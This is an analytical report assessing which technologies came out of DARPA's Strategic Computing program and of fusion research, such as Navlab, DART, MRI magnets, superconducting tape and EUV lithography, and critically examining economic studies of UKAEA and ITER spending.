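Ronald Ohlander, who managed that research, worried that Martin Marietta would be too busy preparing demonstrations to test new ideas. He arranged for Carnegie Mellon to build a cheaper vehicle for experiments, and DARPA set aside $1.2 million for the first two vehicles, compared with more than $13 million for the first phase of the land vehicle. Carnegie Mellon already had a small outdoor robot, the Terregator, but it had become too limited. The new vehicle, Navlab, was a van with room for computers and for graduate students, who could fix programs on the spot. The research problem and the reason for the funding therefore came from the land vehicle project, but most of the expertise was Carnegie Mellon's own.

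One of those students, Dean Pomerleau, built ALVINN. He used a neural network, which learns from examples, while other programs looked for road edges using rules written by people. The network took in a coarse image of the road and produced a steering direction. During training, the computer compared each output with the correct direction and slightly adjusted the strength of the network's connections to reduce the error. The version Pomerleau described in 1988 was trained on about 1,200 simulated images.

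Navlab gave Pomerleau a vehicle on which to test his network, ALVINN, and Strategic Computing had also paid for Warp, the fast computer he used to train it. The training method came from psychologists and computer scientists working on other problems. By 1990 ALVINN was ready to drive on the Pennsylvania Turnpike. In 1995 a later Carnegie Mellon vehicle steered itself for 98% of a trip across the country to San Diego, while people worked the pedals. It used Pomerleau's newer program, RALPH, which combined learning with an explicit model of the road, a little like the one in the Autonomous Land Vehicle. By then much of the equipment was ordinary commercial hardware.

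No vehicle finished the first Grand Challenge, a 142-mile desert course. Carnegie Mellon's went furthest, a little over seven miles. In 2005 five vehicles completed a similar course. Stanford won, with two Carnegie Mellon vehicles close behind. In 2007 Carnegie Mellon won a race through mock city streets. Red Whittaker, who led the Carnegie Mellon teams, had worked on the university's robot vehicles in the 1980s. Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's, had taught at Carnegie Mellon. Google later hired Thrun and several other veterans of the races to develop driverless cars.

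Navlab's main contribution to the races was therefore people with experience making robots drive. The winning vehicles relied on laser scanners, satellite positioning, detailed maps and computers far more powerful than any Strategic Computing had produced, and they did not use ALVINN to steer.

Driverless cars would almost certainly have come without Strategic Computing, though perhaps later and from different companies. Researchers in Europe were developing them too. In 1987 a van built by Ernst Dickmanns and his colleagues in Munich drove itself at about 60 miles an hour on an empty stretch of autobahn, faster than Navlab could go. European carmakers and governments began a large research program of their own that year.

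Strategic Computing helped to build up the Carnegie Mellon group, and members of this group later helped to develop driverless cars. The claim that driverless cars came from the program's land vehicle is exaggerated. Nobody has estimated how many years the program saved in their development.

### Did DART repay DARPA's spending on AI?

The most flattering claim about the program concerns DART, software for planning military movements of troops and equipment. Planners had to choose ships and aircraft, decide how to load them and set their routes, which could take weeks for a large move. DART cut this to hours and could produce more than one plan. In 1990 the military used it to move the Army's VII Corps from Germany to the Persian Gulf before the war with Iraq.

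Roland and Shiman write that DART "is said to" have contributed enough to the war to justify everything Strategic Computing spent on AI, but they don't identify who said it or give any figures. A well-known AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig reports a larger claim, which it attributes to DARPA, that DART more than repaid the agency's 30-year investment in AI. The textbook shows no calculation either.

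If DARPA had spent only $20 million a year on AI for 30 years, DART would have had to save $600 million to repay that spending. Suppose DART had replaced 1,000 planners for six months, each costing $100,000 a year. That would have saved $50 million, or one twelfth of the total. The rest would have to come from sending fewer ships and aircraft or from the military value of getting troops in place sooner. Such savings are possible, since moving an army is very expensive, but to measure them, somebody would have to compare DART's plans with the ones officers would have made without it.

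DART was part of Strategic Computing, though it was not in the 1983 plan. Barry Boehm, who became director of DARPA's computing office in 1989, chose it as one of four small, practical applications for the program's last years. It was a military application of AI, so its wartime use is not a spinoff. The evidence supports the claim that DART was useful in the Gulf War. Whether it repaid the program's spending on AI, or 30 years of DARPA's AI spending, is undecided, and a claim that it did needs a figure for how much DART saved.

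### Was the program a failure?

Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing "failed for want of connection", because its parts never came together as machine intelligence. They still think the initiative probably spent its money as effectively as any government research program, and more effectively than most. They don't compare it with other programs in enough detail to support that ranking.

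Alic thought it misleading to call the program a failure. It combined research, which other scientists judge by whether they build on it, with equipment development, which the military judges by using the equipment, so no single measure fits both. He also argued that 2003 was too early to look for many results, since military equipment can take 15 or 20 years to reach the field. He admitted that there seemed to be few civilian spinoffs by then, but pointed out that DARPA's computer network had grown for decades before the public discovered the Internet.

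Alic's caution is reasonable for the research, but less so for the three applications, because DARPA had set dates and targets for them. His comparison with the Internet is also selective, since very few research projects become as important. More evidence of spinoffs has appeared over time, such as driverless taxis and the Mach code in phones. But the program's share of the credit has also become smaller and harder to measure, because others have spent far more on these technologies since 1993 than DARPA did before.

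Gilliam views the applications more favorably, arguing that they were useful even when they failed because they forced researchers to try their ideas under realistic conditions. The Air Force's managers similarly said that the pilot's assistant had uncovered many gaps in the technology. Gilliam relies heavily on Roland and Shiman for the events, so his account doesn't independently confirm theirs, but his argument is plausible.

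In the program's work on autonomous vehicles, realistic tests seem to have helped both Martin Marietta and Carnegie Mellon, but the deadlines that made the program easier to sell to Congress got in the way of the research. Martin Marietta had the larger budget and the public demonstrations, and it ended up looking for existing methods that would get it through the next demonstration. Carnegie Mellon had the same practical goal but no such schedule, so its researchers could work on methods that were promising but still slow.

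DARPA never published a full review of what its $1 billion had bought, and Congress didn't ask for one. Roland and Shiman recommend that Congress require such a review whenever it pays for a project on this scale. If Congress had required one in 1993, reviewers could have asked the people who knew which budget paid for Mach and how much DART had saved.

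## Which technologies came out of fusion research?

Fusion research led to a supercomputing center and a computer network that American scientists still use, along with some specialized machines for laboratories and hospitals. It contributed much less to MRI scanners and computer chips, the most familiar technologies that its advocates credit to it.

Congress asked the Department of Energy what fusion research had contributed to other fields, a question it never asked DARPA about Strategic Computing. The department passed the question to its Fusion Energy Sciences Advisory Committee (FESAC). The reply, *Applications of Fusion Energy Sciences Research* (Wendt, Callis and colleagues, 2015), listed more than a hundred applications, including aircraft catapults and egg pasteurization.

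### How fusion works and how far it has got

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy. Most experiments use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to reach about 100 million degrees before many of the nuclei fuse. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have broken up into nuclei and electrons.

Magnetic fusion holds the plasma in a magnetic field, which charged particles spiral along but have trouble crossing. The most successful design is the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber surrounded by coils. The plasma is much thinner than air, so the field has to keep it hot for seconds or longer while the nuclei collide. A stronger field can do this in a smaller machine, so tokamak builders want superconductors, which carry electric current without resistance when they are cold enough.

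Laser fusion, the main form of inertial fusion, crushes a tiny capsule of fuel so quickly that some of the fuel fuses before it can fly apart. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, 192 laser beams enter a cylinder a few millimeters long and heat its walls, which give off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the outside of the capsule, and the recoil drives the rest inward.

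No fusion machine has yet supplied electricity to a grid. NIF is the only one that has released more fusion energy than it put into its target. Shankland (2026) acknowledges this in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a post on the blog of CFS, which hopes to be second. NIF first did it in December 2022. Its record, from April 2025, is 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, according to OKDiario's *California fires the world's largest energy laser at a target*. *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026), a Russian news report from November 2026, described one reason for the improvement. Livermore's researchers had made the concentration of tungsten in the capsule's shell rise and fall gradually, and the yield was up to 2.2 times that of the closest comparable shot with the old design.

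But NIF's lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, and even the record shot released only about 3% as much energy. A power plant would also need 5 to 20 shots a second, and NIF had achieved ignition only ten times by October 2025.

ITER, an international tokamak under construction in southern France, is supposed to release ten times as much fusion energy as its heating systems put into the plasma, though it won't generate electricity. Its builders installed the seventh of nine sections of the reactor's core in late November 2026 and expect to install the last two by mid-2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). The sixth went in almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), but the project as a whole is late. Under the schedule in 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора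 ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*, experiments begin in 2034 and deuterium-tritium fusion begins in 2039, four years later than ITER planned in 2016.

Private companies promise to be faster. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which grew out of MIT's fusion center, plans to switch on a tokamak called SPARC in 2027 and connect a power plant in Virginia to the grid in the early 2030s. Helion agreed to supply Microsoft with 50 megawatts by 2028, according to Fakti.bg's *The construction of the worlds first fusion power plant*. In September 2026, *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported that the company was hedging on that date, and a week later *Helion funding round grows to $500M* (Stiffler, 2026) also described the timeline as uncertain. Pacific Fusion aims by 2030 to get more energy out of fusion than its machine stores at the start of a shot, which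 nobody has done.

Some of these companies rely heavily on public research. Inertia Enterprises (2026), for example, has licensed nearly 200 of Livermore's patents for use in a laser fusion plant. If the plant works, its fusion power won't be a spinoff, because fusion power was a goal of the research.

### The committee's list

Wendt and colleagues are a reasonable place to start, but they were not neutral. Most of the seven worked on fusion or plasmas, and Richard Callis, the vice chair, worked for General Atomics, which runs a large tokamak. They asked more than 1,000 people in related fields for examples of benefits that had resulted or were "likely to result", and received 100 responses. They did not ask what would have happened without fusion research.

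The list mixes technologies that came from fusion research with others that merely involve a plasma. Fluorescent light bulbs and the magnetron, which produces the microwaves in a kitchen oven, are not fusion spinoffs because both existed before any country had a fusion program. Shops were selling fluorescent bulbs in the late 1930s, and British physicists built magnetrons for radar in 1940.

FESAC's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Fusion Energy Sciences Advisory Committee* (2015) record members' own doubts about a draft they discussed in July 2015. Richard Groebner, another General Atomics scientist, asked whether "inflated claims are being made" and how much credit fusion could take. Don Rej, the acting chair, had noticed many phrases like "could" and "being developed" in the survey responses, and asked what had actually "crossed home plate". For example, the final report says that using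 the egg pasteurizer to treat eggs in the shell could prevent more than 110,000 cases of salmonella a year, but this assumes that producers treat every egg in the country.

Members also voted to remove a table of economic figures. Philip Efthimion of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory had explained that the table was included because Congress wanted a return on its investment "even while they wait for fusion energy". The published version still calls the economic impact "unquestionably large", but notes that fusion's share is hard to separate from that of other contributors.

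### Superconducting wire and MRI

An MRI scanner needs a strong, steady magnetic field in a space big enough for a person, and most hospital scanners produce it with coils of superconducting wire. Wendt and colleagues list MRI among the contributions of magnetic fusion research but do not explain the connection.

MRI grew out of nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), not fusion research. Physicists discovered NMR in the 1940s, and chemists use it to work out the structure of molecules. The wire in hospital scanners is made of niobium-titanium, an alloy that metallurgists developed in the early 1960s. Particle accelerators did more than fusion to turn it into an industrial product. In the 1970s the Rutherford Laboratory in Britain worked out how to make a good magnet cable from it. Fermilab, near Chicago, then bought enough for about 1,000 magnets in the Tevatron, an accelerator that started up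 in 1983, just as hospitals were beginning to buy superconducting scanners.

Fusion laboratories also bought niobium-titanium. Livermore used it in a large magnetic fusion machine, which the government shut down in 1986 before it had run any fusion experiments. Such orders must have given the manufacturers some useful practice, so the claim that fusion research helped develop the wire in MRI scanners is exaggerated rather than false.

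ITER's largest superconductor orders were for niobium-tin, which is brittle and harder to make than niobium-titanium. ITER needed it because the field at its main coils reaches nearly 12 tesla, and niobium-titanium stops superconducting above roughly 10. Hospital scanners can use niobium-titanium because they usually run at 1.5 or 3 tesla. ITER ordered more than 500 tonnes of niobium-tin when the whole world had been producing about 15 tonnes a year, and manufacturers expanded to roughly 100 tonnes a year to meet the demand.

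In 2009 the German company Bruker won a contract to supply 37 tonnes of wire for ITER. The *Study on the impact of the ITER project activities in the EU*, which includes a case study of Bruker, values the contract at €22.8 million in one place and €24.5 million in another. ITER's specifications were stricter than Bruker's usual ones, so the company had to solve problems with the quality of its wire, and its whole production line became more reliable. The people it hired for the contract later joined its medical business and took their experience with them.

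The claimed improvement in Bruker's manufacturing is credible, although the evidence is mainly the company's own account, and the researchers chose their cases together with the European agency that had awarded the contract. The case study exaggerates when it also credits ITER with helping to make niobium-tin the standard material for high-end NMR and MRI magnets. The most powerful NMR magnets already needed niobium-tin, and Bruker was selling 21-tesla instruments years before it had the ITER contract. Bruker's annual output of superconducting wire doubled, from 30,000 to 60,000 kilometers, but some of the increase may have come from its purchase of a major competitor in 2016. Little of this affected ordinary hospital scanners, which still use niobium-titanium.

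### Has fusion made superconducting tape cheaper?

The newest fusion magnets use high-temperature superconducting tape, a thin metal ribbon with a ceramic coating. The coating superconducts only below about −180°C, which is warm for a superconductor. When cooled much further, it can carry large currents in magnetic fields too strong for niobium-tin, which is why CFS thinks it can build a small tokamak.

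| Superconductor | Main uses | Fusion's part |
|---|---|---|
| Niobium-titanium wire | Hospital MRI, accelerators | One buyer among several |
| Niobium-tin wire | High-field NMR, ITER's main coils | Largest order, placed after NMR makers had adopted it |
| High-temperature tape | Compact fusion magnets, some power cables | Very large buyer, but not the inventor |

CFS has had plenty of money to spend on tape. It raised $863 million in 2025, and *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* (Proctor, 2026) describes the $1 billion it added in July 2026. In September 2026 it ordered 10,000 kilometers of tape from the Japanese company Fujikura, in what CFS calls the largest deal of its kind. *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan's Fujikura* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the order is about twice what CFS needed for SPARC, whose magnets it was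 assembling in 2025 and 2026. Fujikura is expanding its factory to fill the order.

So fusion companies have increased the supply of tape, or soon will. Their effect on its price is unknown, because CFS did not disclose what it paid. Manufacturers price tape by the kiloampere-meter, the amount needed to carry 1,000 amperes over one meter. CFS's figures imply an order of about three million of these units, so each $10 difference in the unit price would change the bill by about $30 million. Larger factories usually lower costs in the long run, but for a few years such a big customer could make other buyers wait longer or pay more.

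Fusion companies did not create the tape either. volny.centrum.cz's *Harmonogram fúzního reaktoru* notes that Fujikura has been developing it for more than 30 years, and CFS was founded only in 2018. The companies are buying large amounts of tape while it is still expensive, as Apollo did with integrated circuits. Apollo's suppliers soon found much bigger customers, but tape manufacturers have not yet done so, and their new factories may have too few orders if the fusion companies fail.

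### Chips, catapults and microwaves

Chip manufacturers use plasmas to etch tiny patterns into silicon. Liquid chemicals etch sideways as well as down, which ruins very narrow features, but an electric field can pull the ions in a plasma straight down onto the surface, where they cut a trench with vertical walls. Wendt and colleagues write that fusion research helped chips keep improving through "advanced plasma reactors" for etching.

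Chip companies and their suppliers developed plasma etching themselves in the late 1960s and the 1970s. Rej told the committee that chemical engineers had done a "fantastic job" of improving the process before plasma physicists funded by the Department of Energy began to help. IBM also discovered that dust floats in the plasma, then drops onto the chip when the power goes off. Fusion programs did train some of the physicists who later worked on these problems, and they contributed methods for measuring and simulating plasmas, but the claim that modern chips depend on fusion research is exaggerated.

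Callis's employer, General Atomics, built the electromagnetic catapult that launches aircraft from the US Navy's newest carriers. Wendt and colleagues say the "enabling innovation" was the precise magnet control that fusion researchers had developed. That is plausible, since General Atomics also does fusion research. But Westinghouse had built an electric catapult by 1946, and power electronics improved for many reasons over the following decades. Design records might show what General Atomics took from its tokamak, but the claim is undecided until someone produces them.

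The gyrotron is a better case, and the claim that it is a fusion spinoff holds up. It produces intense, very high-frequency microwaves, and engineers developed it largely to heat fusion plasmas. Chemists at MIT realized that the same microwaves could strengthen faint NMR signals by transferring the alignment of electrons to atomic nuclei. Making a signal ten times as clear by repetition takes 100 times as many measurements, because random noise averages out slowly. A tenfold stronger signal can therefore reduce a 100-day experiment to one day. Few other customers needed gyrotrons of this kind, so it is hard to see who else would have paid for them.

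MIT's fusion center also helped to design a small superconducting accelerator for treating cancer with protons. According to Wendt and colleagues, it is about 40 times smaller than a conventional machine, and a hospital in St. Louis began treating patients with a commercial version in 2013. Fusion researchers did help to shrink the machine, but nuclear physicists had already built similar superconducting accelerators, and hospitals already offered proton therapy.

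### Remote handling

Nobody will be able to work inside ITER once fusion has made it radioactive, so robots will have to replace the 54 removable blocks of the exhaust system at the bottom of the chamber. Each block weighs 10 tonnes and has to be positioned with millimeter precision. The Finnish research institute VTT and a university in Tampere have tested equipment for this on a full-size model.

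Remote handling did not originate in fusion research. In the late 1940s Raymond Goertz at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, built mechanical arms for moving radioactive material behind a shield. Fusion made the task harder. At JET, a European tokamak in England, operators replaced the exhaust system by remote control in 1998. Engineers from the same site now work on dismantling old nuclear plants.

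The individual spinoffs are small. VTT says that a method for cleaning radioactive dust off components is now also used in metal surface treatment and electronics. In Belgium, two researchers who had designed radiation-resistant chips for ITER licensed the design and founded a company, MAGICS, in 2015. According to the EU study, two years later it had five employees and still got about half its revenue from ITER. The license shows that the technology came from fusion research, so MAGICS does count as a fusion spinoff. But satellite manufacturers had been buying radiation-resistant chips from other companies for decades, and in the same study VTT reported similar benefits from its earlier work for CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

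### A supercomputer for everyone

In 1974 the government opened a computing center at Livermore for magnetic fusion researchers, who needed to simulate plasmas too complicated to work out by hand. Most of the researchers worked elsewhere, so the center built a network that let them use its computers from their own laboratories.

Other scientists soon wanted the same service. In the 1980s the Department of Energy combined the fusion network with one for particle physicists to form ESnet, which now connects the department's laboratories. The computing center also opened to the department's other researchers. It is now the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in Berkeley and has more than 10,000 users in fields from climate science to chemistry.

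Wendt and colleagues mention supercomputers and networking only in one line of a table, but this is probably magnetic fusion's best-documented byproduct. NERSC and ESnet did come from fusion research, as claimed. Supercomputers and networks already existed, but fusion research showed early on that scientists across the country could share a large machine. When the National Science Foundation set up its own supercomputer centers in the mid-1980s, the one in San Diego, which General Atomics ran, used an operating system from Livermore.

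Without fusion research, the Department of Energy would almost certainly have built something similar. Particle physicists had their own network, and by 1985 many scientists were demanding supercomputers. Fusion researchers got a head start of perhaps five to ten years, and everybody else got a shorter one.

### Laser fusion and nuclear weapons

Livermore designs nuclear weapons, and the conditions inside a fusion capsule resemble those in a hydrogen bomb. Weapons research was a main purpose of the lab's laser program from the beginning. It became more important after 1992, when the United States stopped testing bombs underground and needed other ways to check its computer models. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, pays for NIF.

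A better model of a warhead is therefore a result of the program's mission. Qubit's *A Földön valaha látott legfényesebb röntgensugarakat sikerült előállítani egy amerikai fúziós kísérletben* (2026) describes an experiment in which a team led by Los Alamos cut windows in NIF's target cylinder to let out an extremely bright burst of X-rays. The researchers want to use such bursts to see how materials behave under intense radiation, which weapons scientists need to know. The same applies to private machines built partly for weapons research, such as that of Pacific Fusion, which has signed a collaboration agreement with NNSA (2026).

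Equipment used in fusion research can also produce results useful to astronomers. Sandia National Laboratories used its Z machine, a weapons facility, to heat iron to the conditions inside the Sun. The iron blocked 30% to 400% more X-rays than theory predicted, which may help explain why models of the Sun disagree with observations.

Wendt and colleagues left out most work paid for by the weapons budget, so their report omits two of the three best-known civilian technologies associated with Livermore's lasers. The first is micropower impulse radar. In the early 1990s Thomas McEwan, a Livermore engineer, was designing a cheap circuit to record the extremely brief signals from Nova, the laser that preceded NIF. He realized it could also pick up radar echoes. His radar sends out very short, weak pulses and checks for echoes only at a chosen moment after each one. Radio waves travel about 30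 centimeters in a billionth of a second, so a receiver that checks 10 billionths of a second after the pulse detects only objects about 1.5 meters away, a round trip of 3 meters.

Livermore licensed the design for products such as gauges that measure the level of liquid in a tank. This radar did come from laser fusion research, because McEwan was solving a problem that the laser had created. But he did not invent this general kind of pulse radar. Larry Fullerton, an engineer in Alabama, had patented a related radio system in the 1980s and disputed Livermore's patents. Nobody has published a good estimate of what McEwan's version was worth.

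Laser peening, the only one of the three that Wendt and colleagues list, strengthens metal parts. A powerful laser pulse turns a thin layer of the surface into plasma, which sends a shock wave into the metal and leaves the surface compressed, so cracks start less easily. Researchers at Battelle, a research institute in Ohio, developed the process around 1970, and General Electric was using it on bomber engines in the 1990s. The claim that it came from laser fusion is false, but Livermore did contribute a laser that could fire several times a second, which made the process fast enough for more commercial aircraft parts.

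### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

The most valuable technology that anyone credits to laser fusion is extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which manufacturers use to print the most advanced computer chips. The machine projects a pattern onto silicon with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer details. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, compared with 193 for the previous generation of machines. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light, so less than 3% is left after ten of them (0.7¹⁰).

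Livermore knew a lot about such mirrors because its scientists used them to study X-rays from laser experiments. In 1988 Andrew Hawryluk and Lynn Seppala proposed using them to print chips. But laser fusion research did not produce the idea. Hiroo Kinoshita, at the Japanese telephone company NTT, had already projected images this way a few years earlier, and Bell Labs in New Jersey was also working on it.

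Livermore did much more to turn the idea into a machine. From 1997 a group of chip companies led by Intel spent about $250 million on research at Livermore, Sandia and Berkeley, and by 2001 the three laboratories had a working prototype. ASML, the Dutch company that now makes all the commercial EUV machines, joined the group in 1999. The claim that Livermore made an important contribution is accurate, but most of this later work was lithography research that companies paid for. Fusion research had supplied experienced people and early progress on the mirrors.

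That head start may not have brought the finished product forward by much. Chip factories did not begin large-scale production with EUV until about 2019, mainly because engineers struggled for years to make the light source bright enough. They eventually succeeded by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser 50,000 times a second. If the light source would have taken until 2019 anyway, having good mirrors five years sooner did not bring any chips to market earlier. The early prototype probably persuaded companies to keep spending on the light source, so it likely saved some time, but the claim that the world owes EUV lithography to fusion research is exaggerated.

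## What do economic studies of fusion spending show?

Economic studies show that fusion spending supports output and jobs, as most public spending does, and that many contractors believe they learned from the work. The studies don't show how much fusion research has benefited anyone else. Public bodies with a stake in fusion research commissioned all the main studies.

### Britain's four pounds for one

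The UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) runs Britain's fusion center at Culham, the home of the JET tokamak. Herr, Duke and colleagues evaluated UKAEA's work in a 2020 report for the government's business and energy department, *The impact of the UK’s public investments in UKAEA fusion research*. UKAEA received £346.7 million from the British government between 2009/10 and 2018/19. Herr and colleagues estimate that its activities and ITER contracts added £1.3 billion to £1.4 billion to the economy and supported about 35,000 to 37,000 job-years (one job for one year each). That is £3.7 million to £4.1 million added for every £1 million of government money.

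They measured the benefit as gross value added (GVA), which is what businesses produce minus the goods and services they buy from others.

| Source of the benefit | GVA, 2009/10–2018/19 |
|---|---|
| Spending by UKAEA's staff | £413 million |
| UKAEA's contracts, materials and other purchases | £587 million |
| ITER contracts won directly by British organizations | £267–364 million |
| Possible spinoffs from ITER work | £31–43 million |

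The first three rows, about 97% of the total, are demand effects. Herr and colleagues calculated them with the same kind of input-output model that NASA uses. Because UKAEA's purchasing records covered only 40% of its contract spending, they assumed that the rest followed the spending pattern of government, health and education. Only the last row measures spinoffs, and Herr and colleagues call it a potential impact. The ITER row is probably too low, because it leaves out subcontractors and companies that won work as part of a group.

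The return looks high mainly because the British government provided only about a third of UKAEA's money, and most of the rest came from Europe. UKAEA spent roughly £1 billion over the decade, and its own activities, without ITER, generated about £1 billion of GVA, a return of about one to one. Dividing that GVA by the British government's share of the spending raises the return to almost three to one, and adding the ITER contracts raises it to about four to one. Attracting European money was good for Britain, but it isn't a return on research, and Britain was also paying into the EU budget at the time.

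### What would have happened anyway?

The headline figure counts everything connected with UKAEA as a gain, which assumes that its engineers would otherwise have had no work. Herr and colleagues devote a chapter to this problem. They accept that the staff would probably have found other jobs, that the investment would have gone elsewhere, and that British companies might have won some ITER contracts without UKAEA.

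They still expect some real gain, partly because the research may help other industries and partly because people may be more productive in fusion than in their next best job. If an engineer produces £50,000 of value a year at Culham and would have produced £45,000 elsewhere, UKAEA has added £5,000, or 10% of the engineer's output.

The study uses 10% as an illustration. The table extends the calculation to other percentages.

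| Share of GVA that is additional | Benefit per £1 million of government money | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the headline) | £3.7–4.1 million | Gain of £2.7–3.1 million |
| 30% | £1.1–1.2 million | Gain of £0.1–0.2 million |
| 20% | £0.7–0.8 million | Loss of £0.2–0.3 million |
| 10% | £0.4 million | Loss of £0.6 million |

Herr and colleagues put the break-even additionality at around 30%, although dividing the government's funding by the total GVA gives 25% to 27%. They call the true percentage "highly uncertain" and don't estimate it, so their evidence can't show whether the benefits so far have exceeded the costs. They nevertheless say the results should give readers confidence that "public money invested in fusion has been well spent". That conclusion requires an additionality of at least 25%, which nobody has demonstrated.

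The comparison also favours UKAEA because Herr and colleagues measured it against a Britain in which Culham had never opened. They could have compared it with public investment in robotics, for example, but decided the assumptions would be too hard to defend. So even the net results leave out any extra return the public money might have earned elsewhere.

On the other hand, the total leaves out UKAEA's contributions to science and to neighboring technologies, because Herr and colleagues couldn't estimate their monetary value. One of their case studies is Oxford Technologies, a company founded by contractors who had operated JET's remote handling equipment. It was registered in 2000 and later developed a robotic arm to help remove melted fuel from the wrecked reactors at Fukushima. The arm has to enter through an opening 60 centimeters wide and reach almost 22 meters. This account comes from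 an interview with the company, but the link to fusion is specific and plausible. If the arm's safety benefits or savings are worth more than the customer pays for it, the difference is a spillover that the input-output model would not count.

The claim that UKAEA returned about four pounds for each pound of government money is exaggerated. It is unclear whether UKAEA has repaid its cost so far. The department excluded the possible future value of fusion power from the evaluation.

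### Three ways to judge ITER's spending

Fusion for Energy (F4E), an EU agency in Barcelona, provides Europe's contribution to ITER. The consultancies Trinomics and Cambridge Econometrics studied the agency's spending for the European Commission's energy department in 2017 and 2018. According to Trinomics' *What are the impacts of the nuclear fusion research megaproject ITER?*, the study was meant to serve as a "communication tool" and support future funding requests. The study found that F4E's spending had created 34,000 job-years since 2008 and returned almost as much in gross value added as it cost.

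Fusion for Energy (F4E, 2026) commissioned a newer assessment from the same two firms and the Italian research institute CSIL. F4E spent €5.62 billion between 2018 and 2024, in 2024 prices. The researchers used a model of the European economy to compare this spending, and planned spending up to 2039, with three alternatives.

| What happens to the money instead | Gain from F4E, 2018–2024 | Projected gain, 2025–2039 |
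|---|---|---|
| Nobody spends it | €5.95 billion; 39,000 job-years | €9.88 billion; 67,400 job-years |
| Governments cut taxes | €3.95 billion; 16,800 job-years | €3.67 billion; 8,500 job-years |
| Governments invest it across the economy | €0.37 billion; 5,500 job-years | Loss of €0.99 billion and 12,700 job-years |

The gain in the first row is measured against a scenario in which the money is never spent. That is useful to an economist checking the model, but governments rarely leave billions of euros unspent. When the gain for 2018–2024 is measured against a general investment program instead, it is 94% smaller.

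All these figures, including the remaining €0.37 billion, are demand effects. The model leaves out any benefit from spinoffs, so the figures aren't evidence of useful technology. F4E's effect is slightly larger because it bought different things in different countries. Compared with the general program, France gained €2.2 billion of GVA, while Germany and Poland each lost about €0.5 billion. After 2025 the general program has the larger effect, because it would spread the money over more countries and industries, including some of the most productive.

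The earlier studies fit this pattern. According to Fusion for Energy, the 2018 study found a gain of almost €4.8 billion over no spending, but only €132 million over alternative spending. A 2020 study by the consultancies LGI and IHS Markit covered two more years and put the gain over no spending at €1.7 billion. Those estimates differ by a factor of nearly three, but the later study also found only a small gain over alternative spending, of €104 million.

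Fusion for Energy (F4E) has publicized the most flattering comparison. Its announcement, *Europe’s economy benefits from F4E activities according to new study*, claims a "tremendous positive impact" and gives the €5.95 billion figure but not the €0.37 billion one. Trinomics says all the comparisons showed a net benefit in output and jobs, which is true of 2018–2024 but not of the projection to 2039. It adds that F4E and the Commission are using the results in negotiations over the EU's 2028–2035 budget.

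### What the contractors said they learned

The 2025 assessment also included a survey of F4E's suppliers, which is more relevant to spinoffs. In the survey, 66% of companies said their staff had gained new skills or knowledge, and 77% reported better technical know-how. F4E was paying the companies for the work, so these figures measure what the firms learned, not spillovers.

The researchers contacted 266 companies and 61 replied (23%), so the 66% represents about 40 companies. The true share among all those contacted would be 15% if none of the companies that didn't reply had learned anything, and 92% if all of them had. It is probably well inside that range, but we can't tell where from the survey alone. Companies that had a good experience, or want another contract, may have been more willing to reply.

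Le Den, Adamsen and colleagues (2018) were more cautious in an earlier study for the Commission, *The European Contribution to ITER*. They surveyed F4E's governing board and the national officials who help companies find ITER work, got response rates of 45% and 36%, and warned that they could not generalize statistically from the answers.

Contractors can reliably report whether they built a new workshop or taught their welders a new method, and an investigator can check. One supplier described welding processes that it believed only four or five companies in the world could match. But contractors know much less about what they would have learned from another demanding customer, and a survey answer of "agree" doesn't measure what the skill is worth.

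The wording of a question can make this worse. F4E's question about employment asked companies whether they agreed with statements beginning "Thanks to the work for F4E", so agreeing that employment had changed also meant crediting that work. A 2007 draft questionnaire by two researchers in Lausanne took a better approach by asking companies to imagine their results over the past decade if they had *not* taken part in fusion research. One possible answer was that they would have done better.

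The survey found less evidence of benefits outside fusion. A quarter of the companies had developed new products or services for other fields, and 7% reported new patents, trademarks or copyrights. One supplier said in an interview that private companies struggled to match the pay at public institutions such as particle accelerators, and that some had lost employees they had trained. These departures hurt the companies, but they were a spillover if an accelerator gained a skilled welder whose training it hadn't paid for.

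Studies of contractors often fail to separate spillovers from the direct effects of fusion contracts. Herr and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Choi and colleagues of 24 companies that worked on ITER and KSTAR, a Korean tokamak. Choi and colleagues found that the companies' sales rose by an average of 19.1%, that they added 238 jobs, and that 62% of them expanded into related fields. Herr and colleagues present all three results as evidence of spillovers. But a contractor's own sales and jobs aren't spillovers, and some of them may come directly from the fusion contract.

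### Checking the survey against company accounts

The 2025 assessment also tested whether F4E's suppliers had grown faster than similar companies without F4E contracts. The researchers matched around 50 suppliers with about 300 other companies and compared how each group changed from one year before the contract to two years after it. This comparison is much better evidence of cause than a survey, although companies that win contracts may already be growing.

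Suppliers' employment grew by about 10% more than that of the matched companies. This evidence is weak. The result is significant at the 10% level, but only if the figure of 0.083 beside the estimate is a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least this large by chance if there were no effect. The table labels the figure as a standard error, which would make the result insignificant, but it makes sense only as a p-value. Some of the extra employees were presumably hired to do F4E's work, so the result combines the effect of F4E's orders with the effect of anything the companies learned.

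The researchers found no statistically significant effect on sales or assets, although 47% of the surveyed companies said their sales had risen. The estimated effect on sales was positive, at about 13%, but with so few companies and only two years of data, it could easily be due to chance.

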